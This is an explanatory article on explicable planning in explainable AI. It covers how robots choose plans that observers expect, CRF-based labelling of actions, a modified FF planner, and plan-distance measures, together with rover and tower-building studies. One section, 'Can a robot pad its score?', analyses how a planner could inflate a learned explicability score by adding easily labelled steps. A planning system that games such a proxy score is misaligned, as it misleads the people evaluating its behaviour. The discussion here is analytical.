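# Explicable Planning and Communicative Behaviour in Explainable AI

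## Why a sensible plan can puzzle the person watching

Explicable planning is a way of choosing what an agent, usually a robot, should do when people are watching it. An ordinary planning program searches for the most efficient way to reach a goal. An explicable planner also measures how far a plan departs from what an observer expects, and it chooses a less efficient plan when the reduction in surprise justifies the lost efficiency. The method is part of wider research on communicative behaviour, meaning actions or utterances that an agent chooses partly for what an observer will understand from them.

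Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues give a standard illustration in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017). A person asks a robot to darken a room that is too bright. The robot could close the blinds or turn off the lights, but it could also stand at the window and keep the sun out with its own body. Standing there may well use the least battery power, since the robot only has to drive to the window and stop. The person, however, expects the robot to use the blinds or the light switch.

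The robot has made no mistake here, since its plan is optimal. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, make the same point with a toddler who plays an optimal chess move. The move baffles onlookers because it does not fit what they believe about toddlers.

### What a planner works with

Automated planning describes a task in a form that a program can search. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment: the robot is at the window, the blinds are open, the room is too bright. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the agent can carry it out), effects (facts that it makes true or false) and a cost. If action $a$ adds the facts $\text{adds}(a)$ and removes the facts $\text{dels}(a)$, then carrying it out in state $s$ gives the new state

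$$s' = (s \setminus \text{dels}(a)) \cup \text{adds}(a).$$

A goal specifies only the facts that must hold at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and a plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less. Some systems instead compute a policy, a rule that gives the agent's action in every state it might reach.

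Suppose that in the darkened room example, driving to the window costs 2, standing in the light costs 1 and closing the blinds costs 4. Driving to the light switch costs 6 and pressing it costs 1. Blocking the sun then costs 3 in total, closing the blinds 6 and switching off the light 7. A planner that uses only these costs parks the robot in the window.

Many planners read such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Drew McDermott and his colleagues developed it in 1998, mainly to make an international planning competition possible. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain lists what all problems of a kind have in common, above all the actions, and the problem gives one starting state and one goal. In PDDL, closing the blinds looks roughly like this:

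```
(:action close-blinds
  :parameters ()
  :precondition (and (robot-at-window) (blinds-open))
  :effect (and (not (blinds-open))
               (not (room-too-bright))
               (increase (total-cost) 4)))
```

### Two models of the same robot

The agent plans with a model, $M_R$, which consists of its actions, their costs, the starting state and the goal. The person watching also has a model of the agent, $M_R^H$, though nobody has written it in PDDL. It consists of the person's beliefs about what the agent can do, what its actions cost and what its goal is.

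One difference between the two models is enough to make a sensible plan puzzling. Suppose that the person in the bright room agrees with the robot about every cost but has never considered that a robot could block the light by standing at the window. Standing there removes the fact "the room is too bright" in $M_R$ but not in $M_R^H$. The optimal plan in $M_R$ is therefore to block the window at a cost of 3, while the optimal plan in $M_R^H$ is to close the blinds at a cost of 6.

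The observer's model of the task can differ from the planner's in any part. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati use a search-and-rescue case in which a robot explores a damaged building while a commander outside follows it on a map made before the disaster. Rubble has closed some paths and opened others. The commander and the robot agree about the actions and the goal and differ only about the starting state, yet a good route can look absurd on the old map.

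Robots that model people are nothing new, but most of them model something else. In human-aware planning, as Zhang and colleagues use the term, the robot keeps a model of the human's capabilities, intentions and activities, so that it can stay out of the way or lend a hand. Such a robot might foresee that the person is about to sit down and read. That forecast does not settle whether the same person will find a robot parked in the window sensible. For that, the robot needs a model of how the human sees the robot, which Zhang and colleagues describe as "one level deeper". (*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* stretches the older term to cover both kinds of model, so the label alone does not show which one an author has in mind.)

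The agent never has direct access to $M_R^H$, so it has to work with an estimate. It must also use its own model when planning, because the plans a person expects may be extremely inefficient for the robot, or impossible. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use the human's model to guide planning without treating it as authoritative.

For robot motion, the estimate is often easy to make because people expect an arm or a vehicle to take a short, direct path, and a designer can build in that assumption. Tasks have no comparable default. Zhang and colleagues compare a robot that carries a cup across a room with one that carries a knife along the same trajectory. An observer will interpret the two very differently.

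### How this differs from explaining a classifier

The best-known part of explainable AI deals with single outputs. For example, when a classifier labels an image, the explanation marks the pixels that most influenced the decision. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, originally focused its explainable-AI programme on such tasks, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020).

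A person watching a plan has to make sense of a whole sequence of decisions. A step that looks pointless may prepare for a later one, so a judgement made halfway through can change by the end. The alternatives may have been ruled out by more constraints than anyone can check in their head. Even a person who could check them all would be relying on $M_R^H$, their own model of the robot, which may differ from the model the robot used to plan.

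The agent also usually has several valid plans for the same goal, so it can give up a little efficiency and choose one that needs no explanation. A classifier lacks this freedom, since a diagnostic system that changed its verdict to match the doctor's expectation would be useless. The 2020 survey leaves explicable plans out of its scope because they conform to what the user expects and so don't need explaining.

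### Explicable, predictable, legible

For years, researchers used the terms explicability, predictability and legibility in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019), a survey written to bring order to the field, distinguishes them. Explicability is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a goal. Predictability is how little doubt the observer has about how the plan will continue. Legibility is how well the agent's behaviour narrows down its goal when the observer has several candidates in mind.

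The survey uses small grids as examples, and a single grid can distinguish all three. Suppose a robot moves one floor tile at a time and never turns back, and its charging station is two tiles to the right and one tile up. A person who expects a shortest route will accept up-right-right, right-up-right or right-right-up. These three routes are all fully explicable, but they are not equally predictable. If the robot starts by going up, only one shortest route remains and the person can foresee every further step, whereas two remain if it starts by going right.

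Now suppose the person does not know the goal and thinks the robot may be heading for a doorway two tiles straight up. Going up first fits both destinations, while going right first rules out the doorway and is therefore the legible move, although it is less predictable to someone who already knows the goal is the charging station.

A route can be both predictable and inexplicable. Suppose the robot has an arm that sticks out, as in the survey's drawings, and the arm might hit a wall. The robot therefore goes down a side passage with a single exit and reaches the station the long way round. The detour looks senseless to a person who has not thought about the arm. But once the robot has entered the passage, anyone who knows the goal can predict the rest of the trip.

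Sreedharan and colleagues turn the three notions into scores. In slightly simplified notation, with $\bar{\pi}$ for the part of the plan that the agent has already carried out,

$$E(\pi) \propto \max_{\pi' \in \Pi^H} -D(\pi, \pi'), \qquad P(\bar{\pi}) \propto \frac{1}{|\text{compl}(\bar{\pi})|}, \qquad L(\pi) \propto \frac{1}{f_{amb}}.$$

The explicability score $E$ depends on the distance $D$ between the agent's plan and the nearest plan in $\Pi^H$, the set of plans the person expects. The predictability score $P$ is inversely proportional to the number of ways the plan could continue in the person's model. The legibility score $L$ is inversely proportional to $f_{amb}$, a measure of ambiguity over the models of the robot that still fit its behaviour. If only the goal is in doubt, the simplest measure is the number of goals still possible. On the grid, if only shortest routes count, a first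 step up scores 1 for predictability and ½ for legibility, and a first step right scores the reverse. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) replaces the counts with probabilities, so legibility becomes the probability the observer assigns to the agent's real goal.

Roboticists knew about the tension between legibility and predictability before planning researchers studied it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, modelled both properties for robot motion and confirmed in experiments that they can contradict each other. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the standard example of a robot reaching for one of two adjacent targets. A straight path is efficient and predictable, but an observer cannot tell at first which target the robot is reaching for.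 The robot's motion is more legible if it curves away early, though this makes the path longer.

In these motion papers, though, "predictable" means that the movement matches what an observer expects for a known goal, which is nearly what the planning literature calls explicable. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) still uses the word in that sense. Zhang and colleagues instead use it for how easily a person can tell which task comes next, and they call legibility in motion planning "analogous to predictability in ours". The analogy is loose, because in their setting the person has given the robot its goal and has no candidate goals to choose between. A footnote in the 2019 survey describes their usage as "somewhat confusing". When the word appears, it is safest to check whether the observer knows the goal and whether the author means the whole plan or only the remainder.

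### What the agent can do about the gap

An agent whose plan would puzzle someone has four options. It can behave as the person expects, reveal its goal through its behaviour, state an intention, or correct the person's model.

Behaving as expected is explicable planning proper. Zhang and colleagues write it as a search for the plan $\pi$ that minimises

$$\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^H),$$

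where $\pi^H$ is the plan that the person anticipates and $\alpha$ sets how heavily a mismatch weighs against cost. Take a crude distance for the bright room: 0 for the expected plan, 1 for any other. Blocking the window then totals $3 + \alpha$ and closing the blinds 6, so the robot switches to the blinds once $\alpha$ exceeds 3. It pays three units and the person notices nothing odd. The person also goes on believing that a robot in the window cannot darken a room. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) takes a match between the agent and the user's expectations as a sign that the user understands the agent. The blinds suggest some caution about that, because here the match leaves a false belief exactly where it was.

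Revealing the goal helps an observer who does not already know it. It does not help in the bright room, where the person set the goal. On the grid, the agent reveals its goal by stepping right first, which does not lengthen its path, but the reaching arm has to take a longer path. The agent also needs some idea of which goals the observer is considering, because otherwise it cannot work out which ones its behaviour has to rule out.

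An agent that states an intention keeps its plan and explains what an action is for. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a household robot drives to the dishwasher, which may surprise a person. The robot should then mention that the dishwasher door is closed and that it is going there to open it. This remark announces a later action, but it also reports a fact the person may have wrong, so in practice stating an intention can also correct a mistaken belief.

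Model reconciliation addresses the cause of the puzzlement by correcting the person's model. The robot in the bright room would tell the person that its body blocks enough sun to darken the room. With that fact added, standing in the window is the best plan in $M_R^H$ too. The rescue robot would report which corridor has collapsed. Model reconciliation lets the agent keep its best plan, and it may be the only option when the expected plan is impossible. However, it requires the listener's attention, and a commander in the middle of a rescue has little to spare.

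Correcting a person's understanding of a robot also cannot remove a dislike. The person may now understand why the robot is standing in the window and still want it to move. In their 2019 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish such preferences from expectations with the example of a robot that vacuums at night. "I don't want this while I am asleep" is a preference, and "I did not think anyone would design a robot to do this" is an expectation. They concede that the two are often hard to tell apart, and that the distinction may make no difference to the algorithm.

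Sreedharan and colleagues classify these options by how they affect the human's model. Explicable behaviour fits the existing model, while legible behaviour changes it implicitly and explanation changes it in words. An informative first step on the grid is therefore more like a spoken correction than like closing the blinds.

Whichever course the agent takes, it needs some estimate of $M_R^H$. In a household or on a factory floor, where everyone knows how a job normally goes, a designer can construct one from norms and protocols. Zhang and colleagues, who did not assume that anyone could do this, asked people which task each of a robot's actions seemed to serve and trained a model on the answers.

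## Learning how people label a robot's actions

Zhang and colleagues want the plan that minimises $\text{cost}(\pi) + \alpha \cdot \text{dist}(\pi, \pi^H)$. The robot can compute the cost from $M_R$, but the distance depends on $M_R^H$. If the robot's designers had that model, they would only have to choose how to measure the distance between two plans.

But $M_R^H$ is hidden, and it may not even contain the same kinds of things as $M_R$. A rover's model distinguishes every resource the rover could pick up, while someone watching may only notice that the rover is collecting something. The method therefore learns the distance directly from how people interpret plans, without estimating $M_R^H$.

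### From distances to labels

The method rests on the hypothesis that people understand behaviour by attaching abstract tasks to actions. For example, when a robot makes a series of arm and gripper movements, an onlooker sees it "picking up a cup". The team supports this hypothesis with psychology research, including Csibra and Gergely's review *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), which describes a strong and early human tendency to interpret other people's behaviour as goal-directed. This research makes it plausible that people label actions, but the experiments still have to test the assumption that the number of actions people fail to label is a good measure of their confusion.

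On this hypothesis the distance becomes

$$\text{dist}(\pi, \pi^H) = F(\mathcal{L}^*(\pi)),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*$ gives the labels a person would attach to the plan and $F$ turns those labels into a number. The expected plan $\pi^H$ no longer appears on the right-hand side. The designer supplies a set of task labels for the domain, such as "collect" and "store", and a person may give each action any subset of them. An action with two labels serves two tasks. An action with none is inexplicable.

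For a plan with actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the explicability score is the share of actions that have a label:

$$\theta(\pi) = \frac{\text{number of actions with at least one label}}{N}.$$

A score of 1 is best, but the objective favours a small distance, so the natural choice for $F$ is $1 - \theta$. Sreedharan and colleagues define it this way in their later account of the method, as the share of actions without a label.

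Predictability, in this team's sense of how easily a person can tell which task comes next, needs a second label per action. The current label is the task the action serves, and the next label is the task the person expects to follow. The team counts a null action $a_0$, which marks the start, and defines

$$\beta(\pi) = \frac{1}{N+1} \sum_{i=0}^{N} \big[\, |L(a_i)| = 1 \text{ and } (\text{next}(a_i) = L(a_j) \text{ or no next labels from } a_i \text{ on}) \,\big].$$

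The square bracket is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. $L(a_i)$ is the current label of $a_i$, and $a_j$ is the first later action with a different current label, or the last action if there is none. An action gets a point if it has exactly one current label and the person either forecasts the next task correctly or expects no further task. An action without a current label adds nothing to either score, which is one reason the two scores tend to rise and fall together.

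### A rover's plan, action by action

The team's example is a rover on a grid of nine locations, numbered 0 to 8. Its goal, which the person knows, is to put a resource into the storage area and observe two marked locations. The rover starts at location 5, a resource is at location 4, the storage area is at location 3, and one of the marked locations is location 0. The person labels each action as it happens, without seeing what comes later.

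| Step | Action | Current label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_0$ | start at location 5 | start | collect |
| $a_1$ | drive from 5 to 4 | collect | store |
| $a_2$ | load the resource at 4 | collect | store |
| $a_3$ | drive from 4 to 1 | observe | store |
| $a_4$ | drive from 1 back to 4 | none | none |

The first drive and the loading go as the person expected. The storage area is now close by, so the person expects the rover to store the resource next, but it drives to location 1. The person can still make sense of this, because location 1 is on the way to a place the rover has to observe. Then the rover drives back for no apparent reason, and the person leaves that action unlabelled. Three of the four actions so far have a label, so the explicability score is 3/4.

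Predictability is much lower, at 0.2, because only the opening forecast, "collect", was correct out of five. At $a_1$ and $a_2$ the person forecast "store", but the next different label was "observe". At $a_3$ the person forecast "store" again, but the rover did something unintelligible.

The third action shows that the explicability score does not measure quite what the objective it approximates was meant to capture. The team describes the drive to location 1 as unexpected, yet it counts in full because the person found a purpose for it afterwards. The distance in the objective was supposed to measure departure from what the person anticipated, whereas the score measures whether the person can find a purpose for each action, which is a weaker requirement. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), a paper on making the rest of a plan easy to guess, draws a similar distinction, in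 which explicability concerns whether some continuation would reach the goal and does not maximise the probability that the observer infers the robot's actual plan.

In the version of the study that Zhang and colleagues posted in 2015, the robot in the bright room breaks the light bulbs instead of blocking the window. This case is awkward for the score because an onlooker would be appalled but could easily label the action "darken the room", and a plan made up of such actions would score 1.

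### Can a robot pad its score?

Since the score is a ratio, a robot could raise it by adding harmless actions that people find easy to label. One more labelled action would raise the rover's score from 3/4 to 4/5. The cost term discourages this. If every action costs 1, the extra step reduces the distance by 0.05 and is worth adding only when $\alpha$ is above 20.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\alpha$ seems to permit padding. They reply that a label depends on the context as well as the action, so people would soon stop labelling redundant steps. This is convincing for human labellers, who gave no label to the rover's pointless return to location 4. But the planner uses a model trained to imitate human labelling, and searches for plans that the model scores highly. If the model detects redundant steps poorly, the planner may well find plans that contain them. Whether padding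 works therefore depends on how much context the model takes into account.

### Predicting the labels

The simplest labelling model would look at each action separately. Sutton and McCallum (2010), in *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields*, use text to explain the problem with this. "New York" is a location, but in "New York Times" it is part of an organisation's name, so a program that labels each word without regard to the labels around it will make mistakes. Similarly, whether a rover's drive across the grid looks like collecting, storing or observing depends partly on what the rover seemed to be doing just before.

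A hidden Markov model, the older tool for such sequences, assumes that each label depends only on the label before it and that each observation depends only on the current label. It models the joint probability $p(\mathbf{y}, \mathbf{x})$ of the labels $\mathbf{y}$ and the observations $\mathbf{x}$, so it also has to account for how the observations arise. This becomes difficult when they overlap, as they do here: the rover's position follows from the action it has just taken. A conditional random field, or CRF, models only $p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x})$, the probability of the labels given the observations. That is all a labelling task requires, and the designer can then add as many overlapping observations as seem useful. (Zhang and colleagues print the joint form in their paper, but the conditional form is the one that defines a CRF.)

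They use the simplest variety, the linear-chain CRF, in which each label is linked directly only to its neighbours. It has the form

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{Z(\mathbf{x})} \prod_{t} \exp\Big( \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(y_t, y_{t-1}, \mathbf{x}_t) \Big).$$

Each $f_k$ is a feature function, usually a yes-or-no test that gives 1 or 0, and $\lambda_k$ is its weight. The program scores a label sequence by adding the weights of the tests the sequence passes and exponentiating the result. $Z(\mathbf{x})$ is the sum of these scores over all possible label sequences, and dividing by it turns the scores into probabilities.

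An example with invented weights uses the rover's last two drives, from 4 to 1 and back to 4, and allows only the labels "observe" and "none". There are three tests. "The label is 'observe' and the rover is at 1" has weight 2, "the label is 'none' and the rover is at 4" has weight 1, and "two neighbouring labels are the same" has weight 2. The sequence observe–none passes the first two tests, for a total of 3. Observe–observe passes the first and third for a total of 4, none–none passes the second and third for a total of 3, and none–observe passes none, for a total of 0. Exponentiating each total and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives observe–observe a probability of 0.57, observe–none and none–none 0.21 each, and none–observe 0.01.

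On its own, the second drive would get no label, but the weight on matching neighbours overrules this. The result is wrong here, because the person left that action blank. Training corrects such errors by adjusting the weights to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. If the third weight falls to 0.5, observe–none becomes the most probable sequence. A plan of 24 actions with four possible labels has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ labellings, but a standard procedure called forward-backward computes the sum in $Z$ without listing them.

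The observations for each action are its description and the facts that hold after it. For the rover's first drive, these are "navigate", the rover at 4, resources at 2 and 4, and storage at 3. The 2015 version also proposed two kinds of features that the rover tests did not use. The first kind describes the robot's motion, since a robot crossing a river might seem to be swimming or pedalling depending on how it moves. The second describes the interaction, such as the robot's distance from the person.

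Zhang and colleagues call a linear-chain CRF very limited in capturing history, but found that the state facts made up for this in their domains. This limitation matters for padding, because the model can recognise repetition only if the current facts or the neighbouring labels reveal it. They expected general CRFs or recurrent neural networks to do better, and Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest transformers. Later work on announcing intentions uses skip-chain CRFs, which link distant steps.

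### Using the labels to plan

The easier way to use the trained model is to select from finished plans. The robot generates a set of candidates, such as all plans within some margin of the lowest cost. It then uses the model to label each one, computes the scores and picks the best plan. This works only if the set contains an explicable plan.

The alternative is to use the predicted labels to guide the search itself. For this the team modified FastForward (FF), which outperformed all the other fully automatic planners at a competition in 2000. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001; online edition 2011) explains that FF estimates how far a state is from the goal by solving a relaxed problem, in which actions add facts but never remove them. In the relaxed problem, a rover that drives from 4 to 1 is in both places at once and never has to drive back. FF can find a plan for this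 problem quickly, and it uses the number of actions in that plan as its estimate.

FF then uses a strategy called enforced hill-climbing. It searches the states one step from the current state, then two steps, and so on, until it finds one with a strictly lower estimate. It adds the path to that state to its plan and repeats the search from there, without ever backtracking.

In the modified version, the search runs as follows:

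1. Take a state from the list of states still to explore, which at first holds only the starting state. If it satisfies the goal, return the plan that led there.
2. Generate every state that one more action can reach.
3. For each of these, compute a relaxed plan to the goal and append it to the actions so far. The result is a rough draft of a complete plan.
4. Have the CRF label the draft, and compute $\theta$ and $\beta$ from the labels.
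5. Combine the two scores with FF's usual cost estimate into a single number, $h = f(\theta, \beta, h_{cost})$.
6. If the best new state has a lower $h$ than any before it, discard the rest of the list and continue from that state alone. Otherwise add all the new states to the list.

The CRF labels the actions chosen so far using both their descriptions and state facts. It has to label the actions in the relaxed part of the draft from their descriptions alone, because that part may be impossible to carry out and its intermediate states therefore mean little. Early in the search, the relaxed part makes up most of the draft.

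Zhang and colleagues do not specify the combination function $f$, and their algorithm omits $\alpha$, the weight that is supposed to set the trade-off between cost and surprise. A reader therefore cannot tell what trade-off the resulting plans represent. The search is not guaranteed to find the plan that minimises the objective, and it is less certain than FF to find any plan at all. Hoffmann and Nebel prove that enforced hill-climbing succeeds whenever no reachable state is a dead end, but their proof requires an estimate that takes whole-number values and is zero exactly at the goal. A blend with fractional scores may not meet either condition. When hill-climbing fails, FF switches to a slower, complete search, but the modified algorithm as printed does not.

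The two scores need not carry equal weight. Zhang and colleagues suggest that predictability may matter little where robots and people don't work closely together. They also point out that someone could use the method to find plans with low scores instead, for example to confuse an enemy.

### Tests with a simulated rover

To test the approach on many plans, the team replaced the human labeller with a program. The rover works on a four-by-four grid with up to three resources, three storage areas and three places to observe. As before, it has a public goal. It also has hidden goals, which are extra locations it must visit for reasons the imagined observer doesn't know, and visiting them makes it wander.

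The program labels an action only if it shortens the plan still needed for the public goal. For example, if a loaded rover's nearest target is a storage area, the program labels a move towards it "store". If two targets are equally near, the action gets no label. This rule makes padding hard, since a pointless step away from the goal gets no label and the step back gets at most one. The tests therefore can't show whether padding would fool a model trained on people's labels.

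The first test measured how well a CRF could reproduce these labels. The team trained it on 1,000 plans with one to three hidden goals, then tested it on plans with up to six. The predicted score was mostly between 50% and 150% of the true one, and accuracy did not noticeably worsen with more hidden goals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the approach works whether $M_R$ and $M_R^H$ are similar or very different. The steady accuracy is encouraging, but the range is wide, so a plan with a true score of 0.6 could be given anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The two models also differed only in the hidden goals, since the rover and its imagined observer agreed about every action and cost.

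In the second test, the team used the model to choose among 20 candidate plans for the same public goal and compared its choices with random ones. The two did about equally well when there were few hidden goals, but the model's choices did better as the number rose. The difference in explicability was significant at the 0.001 level at nearly every setting. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and the 20 candidates came from 20 problems with different hidden goals. The most explicable plan may simply be the one with the fewest hidden goals, and a real robot cannot drop some of its goals to make its plan more explicable.

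The third test compared the modified planner with ordinary FF in six trials of 100 problems, with up to six hidden goals. It included only problems where the model predicted an explicability below 0.85 for FF's plan, which left room for improvement. When the search used only the explicability score, explicability rose significantly in every trial and predictability rose less clearly. When it used only the predictability score, both rose significantly.

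Zhang and colleagues put the price at about 10% in extra plan length. Their own figures for the predictability runs average out lower:

| Trial | FF, mean steps | Modified planner, mean steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 24.0 | 26.3 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 4.6% |
| 4 | 23.9 | 24.0 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 5.9% |
| 6 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 11.6% |

The six means total 138.4 steps for FF and 147.4 for the modified planner, an increase of 6.5%. The increase is close to or above 10% in only two of the six trials. Every rover action has the same cost, so plan cost rises by the same percentage as the number of steps.

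### The tower-building study

The study with human participants used a physical robot that built towers from blocks on a table, in a setting meant to resemble a factory where robots work beside humans. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift. They looked the same as the light ones, and only the robot could tell them apart, using markers. The plan that took the least effort could therefore be longer than the one a person would expect. In the illustrated example, that plan stacks two light blocks on top of a heavy one, while the explicable plan takes more effort because the robot has to lift the heavy block.

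The training data came from 23 problems, all with towers three blocks high. The team wrote and labelled the plans by hand. In 4 of the 23 problems, the optimal plan was not the most explicable one. The team then renamed the blocks in every plan to produce about 15,000 training examples. The renaming stops the model from attaching meaning to a block's name but adds no new behaviour. Zhang and colleagues present the small number of distinct plans as a strength, but it also gives a reason to question the choice of a CRF, since Sutton and McCallum cite an argument that joint models such as hidden Markov models can have the advantage when data are scarce.

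For the test, the team chose eight new problems with towers of three to five blocks. They filmed the robot carrying out two plans for each problem, one from a planner that minimised cost and one from the modified FF. Thirteen people recruited on campus watched the videos, labelled every action and then rated how comprehensible each plan was, from 1 to 10.

| | Cheapest plan | Explicable plan |
|---|---|---|
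| Actions with a label | 77.8% | 97.3% |
| Mean explicability score | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mean rating out of 10 | 6.92 | 9.65 |

The differences in score and rating were both significant at the 0.001 level. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.78 between the scores and ratings for the explicable plans and 0.67 for the optimal ones. This agreement is the study's best evidence that the share of labelled actions tracks something people care about. However, each participant rated a plan immediately after labelling it, and someone who has just left three actions blank is unlikely to rate the plan 10.

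Participants had only one label, "building tower", so they judged only whether each action helped, and there was no next task to predict. The study therefore left out predictability. The team cites limited access to participants and expects the result to carry over, since the explicability and predictability scores are correlated by definition. The human evidence supports the idea that people notice steps that look useless, but it does not test the part of the hypothesis that people divide a plan into several tasks and follow the transitions between them.

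The size of the improvement also depends on which problems the team chose. They generated test problems only where plans were more likely to look odd, which fairly tests whether the method can help but gives little evidence of how often a robot needs it. If the 4 in 23 from the training set were typical, and the method gained 19.5 percentage points on those problems and nothing on the others, the average gain would be about 3.4 points. Those 23 problems weren't a random sample either, so this is only a rough estimate.

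The study compared the learned method only with a planner that knew the blocks' weights and minimised cost, so it can't show how much the learning contributed. People who can't see that a block is heavy presumably expect the robot to use as few steps as possible, so a planner that ignored the weights and minimised the number of steps might have produced many of the same explicable plans without training. The study also doesn't report the costs of the robot's plans. Its participants only watched the robot, but a later extension covers plans in which the human acts too.

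### Where the labels come from

Every new domain needs its own labelled plans, and labelling them by hand limits how widely the method can be used. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) explores whether a language model could stand in for the observer. In one prompt, the model must imagine that it expects a robot to go three cells down and two right. The robot, which has information about obstacles that the observer lacks, instead goes three cells right, three down and one left. The model must then answer yes or no to whether the plan is explicable.

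The prompt defines a plan with unnecessary actions as inexplicable, so the right answer is no. The rover program's rule would be far more lenient and score the plan 0.86, because six of the robot's seven moves bring it closer to its goal and only the third step to the right takes it further away. Labels for single actions can distinguish this detour from aimless wandering and show a planner which action to change, which a yes-or-no verdict on the whole plan can't do.

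Sreedharan and colleagues call the labelling approach "model-free" because the trained labeller serves as a proxy for $M_R^H$, so nobody has to construct that model. If a designer can write down $M_R^H$, the robot can derive the expected plan from it and directly measure the distance between that plan and its own.

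## Measuring how far a plan lies from the expected one

Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assume that a designer can write $M_R^H$ in the same planning language as $M_R$. The person knows the robot's starting state and goal, so the two models differ only in what each action requires, changes and costs. An ordinary planner can then compute the plans the person expects, which the team takes to be the lowest-cost plans in $M_R^H$.

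The robot cannot simply carry out one of these plans, since they may be impossible or far too inefficient for it. It uses them only to judge how odd each of its own plans would look, which requires a way to compare two plans.

### Three distances

Kulkarni and colleagues borrow three measures that planning researchers had used to generate sets of diverse plans. Each compares the robot's plan $\pi$ with an expected plan $\pi^H$.

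The action distance compares the sets of actions that occur in the two plans, $A(\pi)$ and $A(\pi^H)$:

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A(\pi) \cap A(\pi^H)|}{|A(\pi) \cup A(\pi^H)|}.$$

It is 0 if the plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. Order and repetition make no difference.

The causal-link distance has the same form but compares causal links. A link consists of an action, a fact that this action makes true, and the next action, which needs that fact as a precondition. With $Cl(\pi)$ for the set of links in a plan,

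$$\delta_C = 1 - \frac{|Cl(\pi) \cap Cl(\pi^H)|}{|Cl(\pi) \cup Cl(\pi^H)|}.$$

The state-sequence distance compares the situations that the plans pass through, step by step. If the longer plan has $n$ steps and the shorter one $n'$,

$$\delta_S = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{n'} d(s_k, s_k^H) + n - n'\Big], \qquad d(s_k, s_k^H) = 1 - \frac{|s_k \cap s_k^H|}{|s_k \cup s_k^H|},$$

where $s_k$ and $s_k^H$ are the sets of facts that hold after step $k$ of each plan. Every step without a counterpart counts as a complete mismatch. (The square brackets come from the later book by Sreedharan and colleagues. Kulkarni and colleagues print the formula without them, which would let the distance exceed 1.)

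A lane change from their car experiment shows how the measures differ. The car moves from lane 2 to lane 1 with three "squeezes" to the left. People expect it to switch on its indicator before the first squeeze, but suppose it does so after the last. Both plans contain the same two kinds of action, so the action distance is $1 - 2/2 = 0$, although other drivers would find the late signal useless.

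To compute the state-sequence distance, take a toy model in which a state records only the car's position and whether the indicator is on.

| Step | State with the indicator last | State with the indicator first | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one third across | in lane 2, indicator on | 1 |
| 2 | two thirds across | one third across, indicator on | 1 |
| 3 | in lane 1 | two thirds across, indicator on | 1 |
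| 4 | in lane 1, indicator on | in lane 1, indicator on | 0 |

The distances add up to 3 over four steps, so $\delta_S = 0.75$. This value depends on which facts the designer chose to include in each state. If each state also recorded that the car is within the speed limit, the two plans would always share that fact, and the distance would drop to 0.56 without any change in the car's behaviour.

The causal-link distance can also detect the late signal, but only if the model connects the indicator to the squeeze. Suppose $M_R^H$ makes a lit indicator a precondition for squeezing, and each later squeeze needs the position the previous one produced. Suppose also that the designer reads the links of both plans from this model. The expected plan then has three links and the late-signal plan has two of them, so $\delta_C = 1 - 2/3 = 0.33$. Without the indicator precondition, the distance is 0.

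Suppose instead that the car pauses for one step and then changes lanes exactly as expected. A passenger would hardly notice, but the car stays one step behind the expected plan from then on.

| Robot's plan | Action | Causal link | State sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator last | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Pause, then the expected plan | 0.33 | 0 | 0.70 |

The action distance is larger for the harmless pause than for the late signal, and the state-sequence distance is nearly the same for both. In this example, only the causal-link distance ranks them as a driver would. A different measure may work best in another domain, so the team used people's judgements to decide how to combine the three.

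### From distances to people's scores

People watch a set of robot plans and give each action a 1 if they find it explicable and a 0 if not. A plan's score is the share of its actions that got a 1. This resembles the score Zhang and colleagues compute from task labels, except that people judge each action directly instead of naming its purpose.

For each of these plans, a program finds the expected plan that lies nearest to it and computes the three distances between them. A regression model then learns to predict the human score from the distances:

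$$\text{score}(\pi) \approx f(\delta_A, \delta_C, \delta_S).$$

Kulkarni and colleagues call the result the "explicability distance", a confusing name because a high value means people are likely to accept the plan.

The nearest expected plan is a guess about what the person has in mind. If several plans are equally good in $M_R^H$, the person may be thinking of a different one, and the measured distances may understate how odd the robot's behaviour seems to them. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that any function learned this way only approximates the distance people use, though they consider it a reasonable guide in many cases.

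### Searching when the score can fall

A plan's cost can only grow as the planner adds actions, and many search methods rely on this, but the share of explicable actions can rise or fall. In one example, a car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. The share is 1 after the turn, still 1 after parking, and 2/3 after the indicator. If a plan instead starts with an inexplicable action, the share can rise from 0 to 1/2 and then 2/3 as explicable actions follow. A planner that always extends the most promising partial plan and stops at the first complete one may therefore miss a better plan.

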